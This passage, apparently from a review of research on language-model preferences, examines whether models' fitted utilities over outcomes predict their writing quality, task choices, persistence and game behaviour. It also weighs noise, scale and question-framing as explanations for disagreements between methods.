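### Working for a preferred outcome

People also show what they value by how hard they work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first repeated the fitting procedure of Mazeika and colleagues with seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and enacting policies.

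The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and at least 0.889 for every model and kind of outcome. Many of these choices were easy to predict, because three of the four kinds of outcome include a number of lives, and the models almost always prefer saving more. Accuracy was still 0.921 for policies, which include no such number.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which version was better without being told about the outcomes.

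| Comparison | Wins, leaving out ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| preferred outcome against a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| instruction to try harder against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "world-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

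The models wrote no better for outcomes they preferred, although they could write better when told to. The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between essays for preferred and dispreferred outcomes. If each tie counts as half a win, even the top of the interval for the win rate falls to about 52%. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably produce a larger advantage. This check is weaker than it looks because Zhou and Ackerman collected the choices at a temperature of zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Like GPT-5.1's unanimous answers about education, these choices show the order of the outcomes better than the distances between them. Still, the difference between saving one person and saving 60 should be large enough to matter.

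In an online discussion of the paper, readers raised several objections, including that the models could tell the competition was fake. The authors replied that harmful outcomes changed the quality of the work in the same kind of prompt, and that suspicion seldom appeared in the models' written reasoning. The first reply is only partly convincing. A model trained not to help with bioweapons may do worse work for a bioweapons sponsor even if it treats the sponsor as fictional, without working harder to save fictional lives.

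Another reader asked whether the models were already doing their best. The comparison with the children's hospital prompt showed that they weren't, because an instruction to try harder improved on that prompt, although preferred outcomes didn't. The same reader suggested that training might have broken the link between preferences and quality, because developers train models to write well for everyone. The authors agreed that testing models without such training would be interesting, but saw no reason to expect those models to act on their preferences more. Others asked for a comparison with people, which the authors said was beyond the project's scope and budget.

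Another problem is that the prompt tells the model not to mention the competition and to "Focus solely on the essay topic." A model that follows instructions closely might take this to mean that it should ignore the sponsor. Harmful outcomes still have an effect, so the instruction doesn't remove all influence, but it may remove a weak one.

The result for harmful outcomes also complicates the paper's conclusion that elicited preferences don't act as incentives. Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes separately and didn't include them in the fitted rankings. If they had, the harmful outcomes would probably have come last, and the rankings would then have predicted at least some differences in quality. So the null result may hold only for the range of outcomes they tested, most of which were good.

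It also concerns only one way of acting on a preference. A surgeon who operates equally well on everyone may still have views about whom to treat first, and you might learn those views from her waiting list but not from how well she operates.

### Where preferences and behaviour agree

Studies have found more agreement in what models choose to do than in how well they do it. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured models' preferences between entities and tested whether they predicted later behaviour when the models weren't told to act on them. According to Zhou and Ackerman, the preferences matched the models' donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. This fits the surgeon's case and makes the null result for writing quality less surprising.

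In the online discussion, one reader cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) as evidence that preferences do drive behaviour. Models in that study rated their motivation for single tasks and, in separate sessions, had to choose one of two tasks and carry it out. They tended to choose the task they had rated higher. When they made the same choice twice, they had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average.

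The relationship is reliable but may be weak for some models. The smallest slope in the study is just above 0.016. If that is the change in log-odds per point, a 12-point difference would raise the chance of choosing a task from 50% to only about 55%.

The writing study replied that it had kept the task the same and varied only the outcome. It added that a model's rating of a task may be a prediction of how well the model will do. If so, models may choose the tasks they expect to be good at. Their ratings and choices would then agree, but the agreement wouldn't show that a model wants anything to happen in the world.

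The rating and the choice may also have agreed because they concerned the same task. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that earlier studies of self-reports relied on broad personality traits, which predict specific behaviour only weakly even in people. Intentions about a particular action predict human behaviour better. We would therefore expect a model's view of "privacy" to predict its choice in a dilemma less well than its view of the two actions available.

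*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also required models to perform the tasks they chose. Across 20 models, the more capable ones had stronger and more coherent preferences, such as avoiding tedious work. This result extends the earlier finding about capability and coherence to choices that models have to carry out, but the paper doesn't compare those choices with effort.

*Value Leakage* (2026) comes closest to challenging the null result on effort. In one experiment, models worked through a task that led to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. Persistence may be a more sensitive measure than writing quality, because a model can more easily give up on a task than stop halfway through an essay. Connecting persistence with utility would require checking whether the models persist longest for the recipients they choose when free to pick.

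A model's actions can also depend on its beliefs, not just its preferences. If it doubts that a sponsor will pay, it has little reason to write better, whatever it prefers. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues account for beliefs by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then finding the costs that best explain the decision given those probabilities. The same approach would help with the writing competition, where nobody asked the models how likely the sponsor was to pay.

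### Noise, scale, changed questions or no common utility

Random variation and differences in scale are the least troubling explanations for a disagreement, because a model could still have a single utility function. They explain little here:

| Disagreement | Could it be random variation? | Could it be scale? |
|---|---|---|
| item prices and offer prices | no, in most of the sets | no, since both are in dollars and some favour opposite offers |
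| Haiku's votes and stated maximums | no, since every vote was yes | no, since more noise would move votes towards 50% |
| forced abstract rankings and dilemmas | unlikely, with sampling switched off | no, since only ranks count |
| abstract rankings and dilemmas, neutral answers allowed in both | yes, because so few decisive answers remain | no, since only ranks count |
| choice tests and games | unlikely, since all three models earned more in every game than predicted | no, since the fit estimates noise separately |
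| choices between outcomes and quality of work | it could hide a small effect | yes, if outcomes have very little influence on quality |

Preferred outcomes affect the quality of work at most about an eighth as much as an instruction to try harder, measured in log-odds. The top of the interval for preferred outcomes is a win rate of 53.6%, or log-odds of 0.14, while the instruction to try harder gives a win rate of 76.8%, or log-odds of 1.20. The utilities might be real and have an effect of that size, but someone predicting the quality of an essay could ignore them.

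Most of the other disagreements could arise because the methods asked different questions, in which case both answers can be right. For example, a general principle leaves out the details of a dilemma, and a scripted partner in a game isn't a recipient of charity.

As with scale compatibility, this explanation makes predictions only if changing the question affects many options in the same way. For example, a model might add a fixed bonus to "yes", or give extra weight to its own earnings whenever it plays a game. An experimenter could estimate that bonus or weight from some policies or games and use it to predict the model's choices in the others. The weight on the environment differed greatly between the three games, which suggests that one adjustment for "playing a game" would not be enough.

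The case against any common utility function is strongest for item and offer questions, which are the most similar because they concern the same rooms, user and currency. Ford and colleagues let the utility of each item take any value, so for the sets that fail, no assignment of dollar values to the items reproduces the average answers. A defender of a common utility function would have to drop the assumption that every dollar is worth the same, or argue that the models misunderstood one of the questions. The assumption about dollars seems unlikely to explain the failures for hotels, since it should matter more for apartments, where the sums are larger.

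Haiku's answers are even further apart, but easier to investigate. Alexander and Kling plan to swap the order of "Yes" and "No". They could also ask whether the household should vote against the policy, and use the same income for the votes and the stated maximums. If Haiku then supported the tax only when "yes" meant supporting it, a habit of answering "yes" would explain its votes. If it still supported a tax of $3,000 under every wording and named a maximum of $1,650, no single utility function could fit both answers, unless the same policy at the same price counted as two different options.
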